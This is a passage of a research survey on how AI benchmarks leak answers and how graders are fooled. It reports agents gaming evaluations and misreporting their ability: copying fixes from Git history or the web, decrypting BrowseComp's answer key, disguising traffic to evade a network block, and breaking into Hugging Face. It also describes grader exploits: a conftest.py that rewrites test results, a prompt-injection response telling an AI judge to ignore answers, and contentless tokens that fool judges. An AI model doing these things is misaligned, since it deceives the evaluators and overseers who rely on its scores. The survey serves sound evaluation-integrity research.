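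A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. Before training, Brown and colleagues' text-only model scored close to the 25% chance level on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images. Those scores alone would have made the two benchmarks look equally free of shortcuts, but training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar. Similarly, when Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23% when prompted to choose and 41% after training.

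Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Test designers commonly ask models to guess to find questions that don't need an image, so those who do this will miss some of these questions.

### What the repairs leave behind

The most common fix is to remove questions that a baseline can answer, or replace their wrong options. This works against the baseline, but often not against anything stronger. SWAG, a predecessor of HellaSwag, chose its wrong answers to fool a set of classifiers, and BERT then solved it easily. GoldenSwag keeps HellaSwag questions that were harder for models to answer from the options alone, but the trained classifier did better on it than on the original. MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer, and the classifier still got 51%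 without the question or the image.

Filtering can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues note that if you delete every contradiction containing "no", the word then indicates that the answer is one of the other two labels. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

MMStar, a more encouraging case, was built by filtering out questions that text-only models could answer and reviewing the rest by hand. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on it with and without the images. On 20.2% of the questions, the models were no more accurate with the image than without it. Chance alone would produce 17.0%, and many of the questions in the 20.2% were ones that every model got wrong both times. For these three fairly small models, the remaining 3.2 points are at most a small leak.

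Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench using statistics about its answers, and measured the effect on a video model that had trained on questions from the same templates. Its score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap between the two widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random didn't widen the gap, so the choice of questions mattered. But the pruning removed 54% of the benchmark, including 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones. The pruned benchmark is therefore a different test, and training on the templates still raises the score without the video by 11.7 points.

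Contrast sets are pairs of questions that differ in one part and have different answers, like Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises. A model that reads only the unchanged part must give both questions the same answer, so it can't get both right. But the changed part may contain new clues. Srikanth and Rudinger checked for simple ones with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. It got 16% of the rewritten SNLI questions right, which doesn't rule out subtler clues. Contrast sets also take work to make. One researcher wrote all 600 of theirs by hand, and another checked them. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) describes an easier method that finds suitable pairs among existing multiple-choice questions.

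Removing the options stops models from comparing them. In Chandak and colleagues' method, answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second language model decides whether it matches the correct one. On a set of math problems, they measured how well answer matching and multiple choice each agreed with a reliable rule-based grader, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Answer matching scored 0.97 and multiple choice 0.26. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models scored over 20 points lower when they had to write the answer.

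Many questions can't be converted to free-answer form because they make no sense without their options ("Which of these..."). Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions from the two benchmarks they converted, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering. They also didn't test whether a candidate could fool the matching model, for example by giving several answers at once. Free answers don't help if the question itself makes the answer predictable. VSI-Bench's numerical questions have no options, yet training on their text raised the blind score from 24.0 to 46.0, a larger gain than on its multiple-choice questions.

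For generated tasks, Shao and colleagues recommend shuffling the variables in the causal-discovery task and drawing the bandit task's seed from a source that an agent can't search. This closes those two shortcuts, but new random questions can still follow the old answer patterns. Brown and colleagues trained their video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates from different scenes. Its score on the original benchmark rose by 20.4 points when tested with the video and by 18.8 when tested without it. Designers who randomize questions therefore also have to check how the answers are distributed.

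## How do AI agents come across the answers during a test?

An agent with a command line or a web browser can search for the answers, so a test can leak even if its questions contain no clues. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes answers that reach a model through training from answers that it gets during the run. Questions written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data, but an agent can still look them up if they are online. A benchmark's makers also can't certify in advance that agents won't get answers during a run, because that depends on what each harness lets an agent access and what the agent does with that access.

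### Later versions of the code

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing. They also removed tasks with installation errors, which left 2,294.

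Each task has a known solution, the bug fix recorded in the project's later history. These projects use Git, a program that records each saved change, called a commit, in a hidden folder next to the code. A tester can use Git to restore the files to their state before the fix, but this doesn't delete later commits from the hidden folder. An agent that searches the folder can find the commit that fixed the bug and copy its changes.

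*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes a run in which Cursor's model Composer 2.5 copied an existing repair using two commands. The first displayed the commit containing the repair, and the second copied that code into the current files. Jain works at Cursor, which sells AI coding tools.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other places where an agent can look, including release tags, the log of where branches used to point, and the database where Git stores the project's contents. A tester who deletes only the obvious pointers to the repair may leave it recoverable. To prevent this, Cursor deletes the whole Git folder before the agent starts, creates a new history with a single commit, and restores the original folder for scoring.

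Jimenez and colleagues considered whether models might cheat by reproducing a newer version of a project from memory. They found that most models scored about the same on tasks from before and after 2023, and took this as reassuring. Their models couldn't run commands, so they couldn't read later commits. Those commits became a problem when testers ran agents, which can run commands, on the same tasks.

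The best-known case involves IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models. Its developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fix from the commit history. According to AiCybr's blog review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated container images (packaged copies of each project and the software it needs) that still contained the later commits. The developers repeated the test in the official environment and got 76.2%, the figure in their *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

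Copied answers made up a quarter of the 81.4% score, or about 20 points, so counting them all as failures would have left about 61%. In the repeat test, the score fell by only 5.2 points. If the two tests were otherwise alike, the model could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks without copying. The number of copied answers shows how often a model used a leak, but it can greatly overstate how much the leak raised its score.

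Fixing the original images doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Jain notes that SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from their images, but Cursor was still using older ones. The leak also reappeared in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as an interim replacement.

### Searching the web for a repair

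Even when a repair has been deleted from the local history, an agent can still find it on GitHub. Jain used an AI auditor to sort 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the repair or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. It searched the local history in only 9% of runs.

Some of these agents had noticed that the problem was old. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in a program called jq, but the copy installed on the test machine was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Another agent found a web page that showed a task's hidden tests and official solution.

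*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model copied official repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When testers blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks but failed the other 114. If its other results stayed the same, its score across all 731 tasks would fall by about 16 percentage points. The model may have remembered some of the 237 repairs, since they were public before its training and blocking GitHub doesn't prevent recall.

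Some lost passes may not be due to the leak, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of the same benchmark. After the leaks were blocked, one model failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed 15 it had failed. Those 15 new passes probably reflect chance or unrelated differences between the tests, and some of the 186 new failures may too.

For their own version of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues remove the later history and let the agent connect only to the server that runs the model. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for outside code as traffic to that server, but the block still worked. In *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs that test, the research institute Epoch AI also describes removing later history and cutting off the network.

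### Searching the web for the test itself

An agent that can search during a question-and-answer test may find a copy of the test with the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations for AI, named and measured this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They checked whether each agent's list of sources included a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

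Agents found a copy of the dataset containing the answers for about 3.4% of HLE questions, compared with about 1% for SimpleQA and 2–4% for GPQA. In one trace, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copy, and submitted the copy's answer instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy fell by about 15% on the questions for which agents had found a copy.

NIST later wrote that blocking Hugging Face had cut performance by about 15%, without mentioning that the drop applied to only 3.4% of the questions in HLE. This omission makes the effect look far larger than it was. If the 15% means percentage points, the loss across all of HLE would be 3.4% of 15, or about half a point. That can still matter in a close ranking. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were only 2.2 points apart on HLE.

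Rerunning the same questions with the source of a leak blocked can reveal a benefit that comparing different questions misses. Agents did no better on GPQA questions for which they had found a copy than on the others. But blocking Hugging Face lowered the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, on the questions with copies. Those questions may have been harder than average, which would have hidden the benefit in the first comparison.

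Han and colleagues' method misses copies on other sites because it only looks for Hugging Face addresses that contain the test's name. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA also fell when they limited searches to pages from before each test's release, so later pages, which could include copies and discussions of the questions, seem to help. The makers of HLE and GPQA had restricted access to their datasets on Hugging Face and added a marker string so that developers could recognize the text and keep it out of training data. But other users uploaded unrestricted copies, sometimes with the marker removed.

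Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of exposure on six medical tests in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. In the mildest, the agent's search results include pages associated with a benchmark. In the second, the agent opens a page that contains the question or its context, and in the third, the page gives both the question and the answer. Most of their experiments use Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches they could inspect in full. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on medical entrance exams. Its accuracy on those questions was about 97%, compared with 84% where it had found only pages associated with the benchmark.

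That comparison is valid only if the two groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful. When the agent found the text of a MedMCQA question but no answer, its accuracy was only 62%. Finding the question is unlikely to make an agent so much worse, so these questions were probably harder to begin with. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, with the highest figure for biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

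The size of the leak also depends heavily on the agent. On MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, Tongyi Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for about 3% of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 sampled questions. In Han and colleagues' study, by contrast, search agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from Hugging Face, perhaps because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews. Improving an agent's search tool can therefore create a leak in a test that hasn't changed.

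### Decrypting an answer key

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. Han and colleagues recommended it for search agents because it measures searching directly, unlike general knowledge tests such as SimpleQA. The published answers are encrypted, so an ordinary search can't display them. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had got past this protection.

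According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model began with a legitimate search for the answer, then identified the question as a possible test item. It went through a list of known benchmarks, ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. Public source code for the test contained the encryption method and the key, so the model wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool couldn't open the encrypted file, but the model found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

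Since anyone could get the key, the encryption only stopped candidates that didn't recognize the test or couldn't put the pieces together.

The effect on the score was small. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety, covers two set-ups. In the one where several agents worked together, an improved detection method flagged 11 of the 1,266 problems as solved in unintended ways. That count includes every kind of unintended solution, so decryption accounts for at most 11 problems. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11, the agents still solved 8, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

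For a single agent, the new method flagged three unintended solutions that an earlier check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction in the other set-up also removed three problems, or 0.24 points, but only after a rerun in which 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. Given that result, it is probably too harsh to assume that the single agent would have failed all three problems without the leak.

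In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass a cybersecurity test. Accounts cited by Angulo and colleagues differ on whether the agents reached an answer key or were targeting the scoring system.

### Finding the paper behind the problem

A scientific problem may come from a published paper that contains its solution. An agent can then find the answer without seeing a copy of the test, so removing copies from the web wouldn't prevent this. Shao and colleagues studied this problem in Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of science problems. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 made 480 attempts each, and 494 of the 960 passed.

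An AI judge reviewed the traces of the passing attempts and found that 331 of these attempts, or 67%, had misleading scores. In most of them, the agent had found the source paper and transcribed its solution. The rate was similar for both models, at 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6.

Shao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 53 traces. The judge caught 29 of the 38 cases in which an agent had transcribed the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer itself. In the other three traces, the model used no tools and answered from memory, which the audit wasn't designed to count. If the judge's error rates here are typical, the true number is higher than 331.

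Shao and colleagues report a score inflation gap of 0.447 between runs with and without the source paper. This is weaker evidence, because the gap depends on sorting runs by how closely their answers matched the paper. A correct answer will tend to match the paper however the agent reached it, so the sorting makes the gap look larger.

The traces are more convincing because they show where the agents got their answers. Both models usually passed once they had found the paper. The score therefore measures both how persistently an agent searches and how well it can work out the science.

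### Answers supplied by the test itself

Sometimes the answers are already in the agent's prompt. Many harnesses have a retrieval step, which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant ones to the prompt. DebugML, a research group, found that a bug in one such step had inserted exact solutions for 107 of 307 programming problems.

Those 107 problems are 35% of the test, so a model that copied every inserted solution could gain up to 35 percentage points, depending on how many it could have solved by itself. A model reads the inserted solution even if it isn't trying to cheat, so nobody can tell from a correct answer how much the solution helped. Reading the prompt leaves no suspicious commands in the trace, so a tester has to compare the prompts with the official solutions to detect the leak.

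The task instructions can give away solutions too. In SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues classed 22 tasks as leaking details of the solution or the tests. Some of the instructions described the official repair file by file. One named the function and the decryption call whose error handling the agent had to change. The corrected version describes only how the program should behave when decryption fails, so the agent has to find the right place in the code.

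Writing such instructions is difficult because they have to be complete without being too helpful. If a hidden test checks for a behavior, a fair instruction must mention that behavior, since otherwise a correct repair can fail. Dan and colleagues' rule was to state the behavior but not how the official repair achieves it. For each corrected instruction, they had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the repair, write a solution from the text alone. They released the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check shows that the instructions are sufficient, but it can't show whether they reveal too much.

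### Is looking up the answer cheating?

People disagree about whether an agent that looks up an answer is cheating or being resourceful. The argument for resourcefulness is that the agent uses tools the testers gave it, often without breaking any stated rule. Programmers also look up existing fixes all the time, and an employer wouldn't want one to spend a day repairing a bug that the project had fixed years ago.

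Angulo and colleagues compare AI evaluation to an exam in which two students score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by having seen the answer key. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information that the testers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. NIST's example is the later commits in SWE-bench. A programmer dealing with a new bug can't look ahead to see how someone else will fix it.

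People who disagree about whether searching for a fix counts as a skill have different jobs in mind. An engineer who maintains an old copy of a public project often faces bugs that others have already fixed, so searching for the fix is a skill in that job. An engineer who receives the first report of a bug has no existing fix to find. SWE-bench consists of old bugs, so its tasks resemble the first job, but people commonly read its scores as evidence of ability at the second.

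All 351 passes from copied repairs in SWE-Bench Pro are good evidence that the model can fix known bugs when it has web access, but at most 237 are good evidence that it can repair bugs nobody has fixed before. Which number to use depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A closer look at the model's behavior wouldn't settle that, because the model did the same thing in either case.

Even when a test allows web access, whether a pass is valid evidence depends on how the agent used the web. BrowseComp tests web search, and finding and decrypting its answer key took considerable skill. But someone who needs an obscure fact won't have an encrypted answer key for the agent to find, so a pass obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the agent would help that person. On Frontier Science, by contrast, an agent that finds the right paper and uses it correctly has done something useful.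 Its pass would be reasonable evidence that it can answer questions from the literature, but not that it could have derived the result.

Jain argues on similar grounds against removing internet access and version history from every test, since some tests are meant to show how well an agent uses the material available to it. Jain advises evaluators to decide what behavior to measure, build a harness that measures it, and describe the set-up when reporting the score. Jain also prefers tests built from private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark. Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting its benchmark, but the argument is sound because an agent can't look up a fix that nobody has published.

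Angulo and colleagues reject the safeguard of simply telling agents not to look for the answers, because whether the score is valid would then depend on whether the agents obeyed.

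## How do automatic graders give credit for work not done?

An automatic grader can give credit for work not done when it relies on something the candidate could have altered. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the line between what a program can safely rely on and what someone else controls. A teacher who lets students fill in their own marks has put the marks on the students' side of that line. The same mistake is harder to notice in tests of AI agents, because the agent and the grader often work in the same folders.

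### Results that the candidate can change

SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch inside a container and runs the tests in that same container. Before running them, it restores the test files that the official repair had changed, so an agent gains nothing by editing those, but it leaves in place any new files the agent has added. The agent can therefore add a conftest.py, the settings file that pytest reads, and use it to change each test's reported result from "failed" to "passed". The grader reads only the reported results. In their account of BenchJack, an auditing program, Wang and colleagues explain that they could pass almost every task this way with a nine-line file, while leaving the bugs in place.

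Restoring the test files undoes any changes made to them, but there is still another way to tamper with the result. Preventing all tampering is difficult because the grader has to run a repair to test it, and code that runs alongside the tests may be able to interfere with them.

Wang and colleagues reviewed known incidents of this kind and sorted the underlying faults into eight classes. They give an example of each from a published benchmark:

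| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | In SWE-bench Verified, a file that the agent adds can change the reported test results. |
| The answers come with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, has all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its parts in its public code repository. |
| The grader runs the candidate's output as code | One part of AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, runs an answer as Python code if it looks like a list. |
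| The candidate can give instructions to an AI grader | WebArena, a test of web browsing, pastes the agent's answer into the grader's prompt without marking where it starts and ends. |
| The grader matches text too loosely | Some WebArena tasks accept any answer that contains the expected text, so one long list of numbers and common words passes many of them. |
| The scoring rules have gaps | If a submission makes the grader of MLE-bench, a machine learning test, crash, the submission gets no score, but later steps don't treat this as a failure. |
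| The grader trusts output that the candidate could have written | FrontierSWE, a programming test, reads the final score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | One part of AgentBench runs with administrator rights and can control other containers on the host machine. |

These classes overlap, and not all of them are failures of trust. Loose matching and gaps in the scoring rules let a candidate pass without altering anything. Excessive permissions rarely break a test by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an answer that runs as code can replace the function that compares answers, so every later question passes too. With the extra permissions, the same answer could take over the host machine.

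Wang and colleagues then used BenchJack to have a coding agent, Claude Code, search ten popular benchmarks for such flaws and write programs that exploit them. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws. Its exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for the exploit to cover them all. The successful exploits most often relied on a shared environment and misplaced trust in the candidate's output.

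This shows what is possible, not what models did when developers tested them. BenchJack had each benchmark's source code and the explicit goal of breaking it, and a model in an ordinary run usually has neither. Wang and colleagues limited the exploits to information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal run, but at least one exploit seems to stretch that rule. In WebArena, the program standing in for the agent also answered the requests meant for the AI grader, which a real model could do only if the testers had set it up to grade itself.

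### Ordinary-looking work

A grader can also go wrong when nobody attacks it. In WildClawBench, a test of long, realistic tasks, an empty book summary received full marks after failing the harness's validity check. Shao and colleagues recommend refusing to score anything that fails the check. MLE-bench's handling of crashes has a similar fault, since an error there also doesn't lead to a failing grade. Testers can catch many such faults by submitting nothing and checking whether the score is zero.

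In another case, the grader accurately timed the wrong thing. Programs often run slowly at first, so timing tests usually begin with a few untimed warm-up runs. The task here was to write a fast routine for spreading work across the parts of an AI model. The harness ran each submission three times as a warm-up, then timed it on the same inputs. Shao and colleagues describe a submission that stored its results during the warm-up. In the timed run, it only had to look them up, which took about 0.009 milliseconds.

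Storing results for reuse is a standard programming technique, so someone reading the code might see nothing wrong. The clearest warning sign was that the program ran faster than any real implementation could. Using new inputs for the timed runs would prevent it from reusing stored results. Shao and colleagues constructed this case to test their auditing method, so it isn't evidence of how agents usually behave. But some tasks in AutoLab, the set of research and engineering problems they audited, also reuse the same inputs between timed runs. They found an exposure in 24 AutoLab tasks, and in 11 of those it came from faults in the grading process.

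A case from an ordinary run is harder to judge. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, includes a task based on CoreWars, a game in which small programs try to disable each other. The grader played 100 rounds in a row against each opponent, and a program could keep some memory from one round to the next. The agent's program alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, then used whichever had won more often for the rest. Shao and colleagues count the score as misleading because the task was to design a single robust program, and this one depended on facing the same opponent repeatedly. A CoreWars player might reasonably call it good design. Resetting the memory between rounds would have prevented the program from learning which strategy worked better.

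A check for cheating doesn't help if the candidate can get around it. Shao and colleagues cite a case from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which an agent moved forbidden code into a part of the program that the anti-cheating check skipped. Grading faults can also lower scores. In one AutoLab task, contradictory settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

### Biases of AI graders

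Programs can't easily grade essays, medical advice or conversation, so many tests use an AI model as the grader. It may choose the better of two answers, score one answer against a list of criteria, or check an answer against a correct one. In each case, the candidate's text becomes part of the grader's prompt, so a candidate might be able to write text that manipulates the grade.

Automatic graders often respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality, such as the order in which answers appear. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several recent models on JudgeBench, where the grader chooses between a correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its verdict on 29.3% of pairs when the answers swapped places. GPT-5.6 did so on 9.7% of pairs without reasoning, and graders that reasoned first did so on 1.4–2.6%.

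Length and style also affect verdicts. The general-purpose graders tested on this were 8.7 to 19.2 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborate than when the better answer was. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most verdicts. Two AI models had checked that the rewrites kept the original content, and Subramanian had told the graders to put correctness first, so they should not have favored the calmer answer, even though a reader might fairly prefer it.

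*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise found that reasoning models were less susceptible to bias. But it found that preferences for length, position and attractive presentation persist, and that a judge that grades ordinary answers accurately can still be swayed by them.

Models also tend to favor their own answers. One might expect clear yes-or-no criteria to prevent this, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that they don't. They used tasks with criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether a piece of code passes a given test. For each grader, they took answers that had failed a criterion and measured how often the grader wrongly passed them. They then divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models:

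Self-preference ratio = wrong passes for own failures (%) / wrong passes for unrelated models' failures (%)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 had a ratio of 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but the mistakes it did make were far more likely to be in its own favor.

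This may happen because a model that misunderstands a problem while writing the code misunderstands it in the same way while grading. GPT-5 may also recognize and favor its own work, since Pombal and colleagues find a link between self-preference and the ability to recognize one's own writing. Both explanations have the same effect on a published score.

The effect also isn't universal. On the simpler instruction-following tasks, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it given the uncertainty. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. GPT-5 overrated itself there by about 4 points compared with a panel of models, and across all the graders, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. The panel is an imperfect standard because its members have their own biases, but a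 10-point shift could easily change the order of leading models.

### Answers written for the grader

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, fooled an AI grader with a "null model", a program that gives the same response to every instruction without reading it. They submitted it to AlpacaEval 2.0, which gave a model 805 instructions and used GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from a reference model.

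Zheng and colleagues tested a null model, which gives the same response to every instruction. They first tried persuasive responses, such as a claim to have met all the grading criteria, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a response that imitated the grader's own prompt, which is like a form with spaces for the instruction and the two answers. The response contained a command to ignore the answers above, then a new instruction to output nothing, followed by two empty answers. GPT-4, the grader, tended to choose the first of two equal answers, so they labeled the empty answers to make that choice count as a win for the null model. They designed the response to work whether it came first or second.

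This response had a win rate of 76.8%, and adding a string of nonsense found by trial and error raised it to 86.5%. The best verified model at the time had 57.5%. Similar responses scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best verified score was 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

AlpacaEval's correction for length bias increased the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The correction compensates short answers for graders' preference for long ones, so it also raised the score of a short answer with no content.

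As in AgentBench, the grader treated what the candidate put in the space meant for an answer as instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested two repairs, and neither was enough. The first was to keep the real prompt secret and publish only rewordings of it. With Llama 3 8B as the grader, an exploit developed on the rewordings still had a 92.1% win rate under the real prompt. The second was a filter for improbable text, which failed to flag the response that had achieved a 76.8% win rate.

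Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, accidentally discovered a simple way to fool a grader while training a model with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, as the grader. The grader received each question, the correct answer and the response, and had to judge whether the response matched the correct answer. The model in training stopped solving problems and began producing short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader accepted as correct.

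Zhao and colleagues then tried ten contentless responses, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table compares how often graders accepted them with how accurate the same graders were on VerifyBench, a test of grading ordinary answers:

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Contentless responses accepted (average) | Contentless responses accepted (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
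| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

When grading a set of high-school math questions, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space as the correct answer to 57.7% of them, which was its worst case. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o graded ordinary answers with almost equal accuracy, but Qwen accepted contentless answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o did. Checking a grader against human verdicts on ordinary answers therefore doesn't reveal this weakness. It also matters for answer matching, which relies on the same kind of verdict.

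The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the failure to graders that solve the question themselves instead of reading the response. One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school math. But on a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

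The review's claim that larger models are more vulnerable is too simple. In the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance of contentless responses rose between the smallest model and those with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell for those with 7 to 14 billion, and rose again for the largest. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but it barely agreed with human graders on ordinary responses.

### What works with current graders

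Current leading graders resist simple manipulation. Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer in each pair, telling the grader that someone had verified the answer and that it should win. The note reversed only 0.4–2.3% of the verdicts that Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 had gotten right without it. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, which suggests that it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer.

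Cheaper graders vary much more. The same note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts by Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model. Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which give a verdict without writing any text. The note reversed none of one model's correct verdicts and 49.0% of another's, so testers have to check the particular model they use.

These results don't show that the leading graders would resist a response like the null model's. GPT-4 also resisted plain persuasion in 2024, but failed when the response imitated its prompt. Subramanian's notes were simple texts that nobody had refined by trial and error against the grader.

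Several fixes help with particular faults. Showing each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results reduces the effect of position, and raised one small decision model's accuracy on JudgeBench by 5.5 points. Giving the grader a correct answer as a reference can remove the effect of length. When the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, the accuracy of a decision model called Jev fell by 12.9 points without a reference answer but only 0.1 points with one. This works only if there is one right answer. On tasks about following precise instructions, another decision model scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

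Checklists, which break the verdict into yes-or-no questions about one answer at a time, also made most of the vulnerable decision models more resistant to the note. But they made one model that had resisted nearly everything more vulnerable to a fake system message, raising its reversals from 5.1% to 21.7%.

Combining several votes reduces self-preference, but doesn't reliably stop graders from accepting contentless responses. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Repeated votes by one model tend to share the same mistakes. When Zhao and colleagues had a single model reason step by step and vote five times, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of contentless responses fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but a smaller Qwen model's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

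Retraining worked best against contentless responses. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments as wrong. Training on the fragments and an existing set of 160,000 examples produced Master-RM-7B, which accepted almost no contentless responses and remained accurate on ordinary answers. None of the ten contentless responses in the test were among the fragments, so the model hadn't just memorized them. But the ten were all of a similar kind, and a candidate could try a different kind.

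### Are these just software bugs?

One could reply that these exploits are ordinary software bugs and are weak evidence against published scores. All large programs have bugs, and a bug that no candidate exploits doesn't change anyone's score.

Some evidence supports this. In Shao and colleagues' audits with complete records, only 6 of the 352 runs with misleading scores involved a fault in the grading process. That proportion is misleading because 331 of the 352 runs came from Frontier Science, where agents mostly found and copied published solutions. But grading faults were also rare among the 1,377 audited runs that remain after excluding Frontier Science, AutoLab and the sets of runs preselected as suspicious. Only 21 of those runs had misleading scores, at most 6 of them because of a grading fault. Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported affect either a single task or a whole benchmark,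 and the single-task flaws barely change the overall score.

The reply is weaker for flaws that affect every task. Wang and colleagues call the worst of these "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". After they patched the benchmarks, almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but a new audit found others. Only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified remained highly exploitable, so a perfect score there could come from repairing the code or from rewriting the test results.

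The low numbers also come from agents that nobody had trained against these graders. In Zhao and colleagues' accident, nobody was looking for a flaw in the grader, but the model learned to exploit one during training because the grader kept rewarding it for doing so. A developer who trains a model against a benchmark's grader, or repeatedly picks the version that scores best, applies the same kind of pressure.

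AI graders' biases can change scores even when nobody exploits them. A software bug may sit unused for years, but a grader's preference for longer answers, or for its own, can affect the score of any answer it reads. Scores on HealthBench shifted by up to 10 points without any candidate trying to exploit the grader.

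## How often do current models take these shortcuts, and what happens to their scores?

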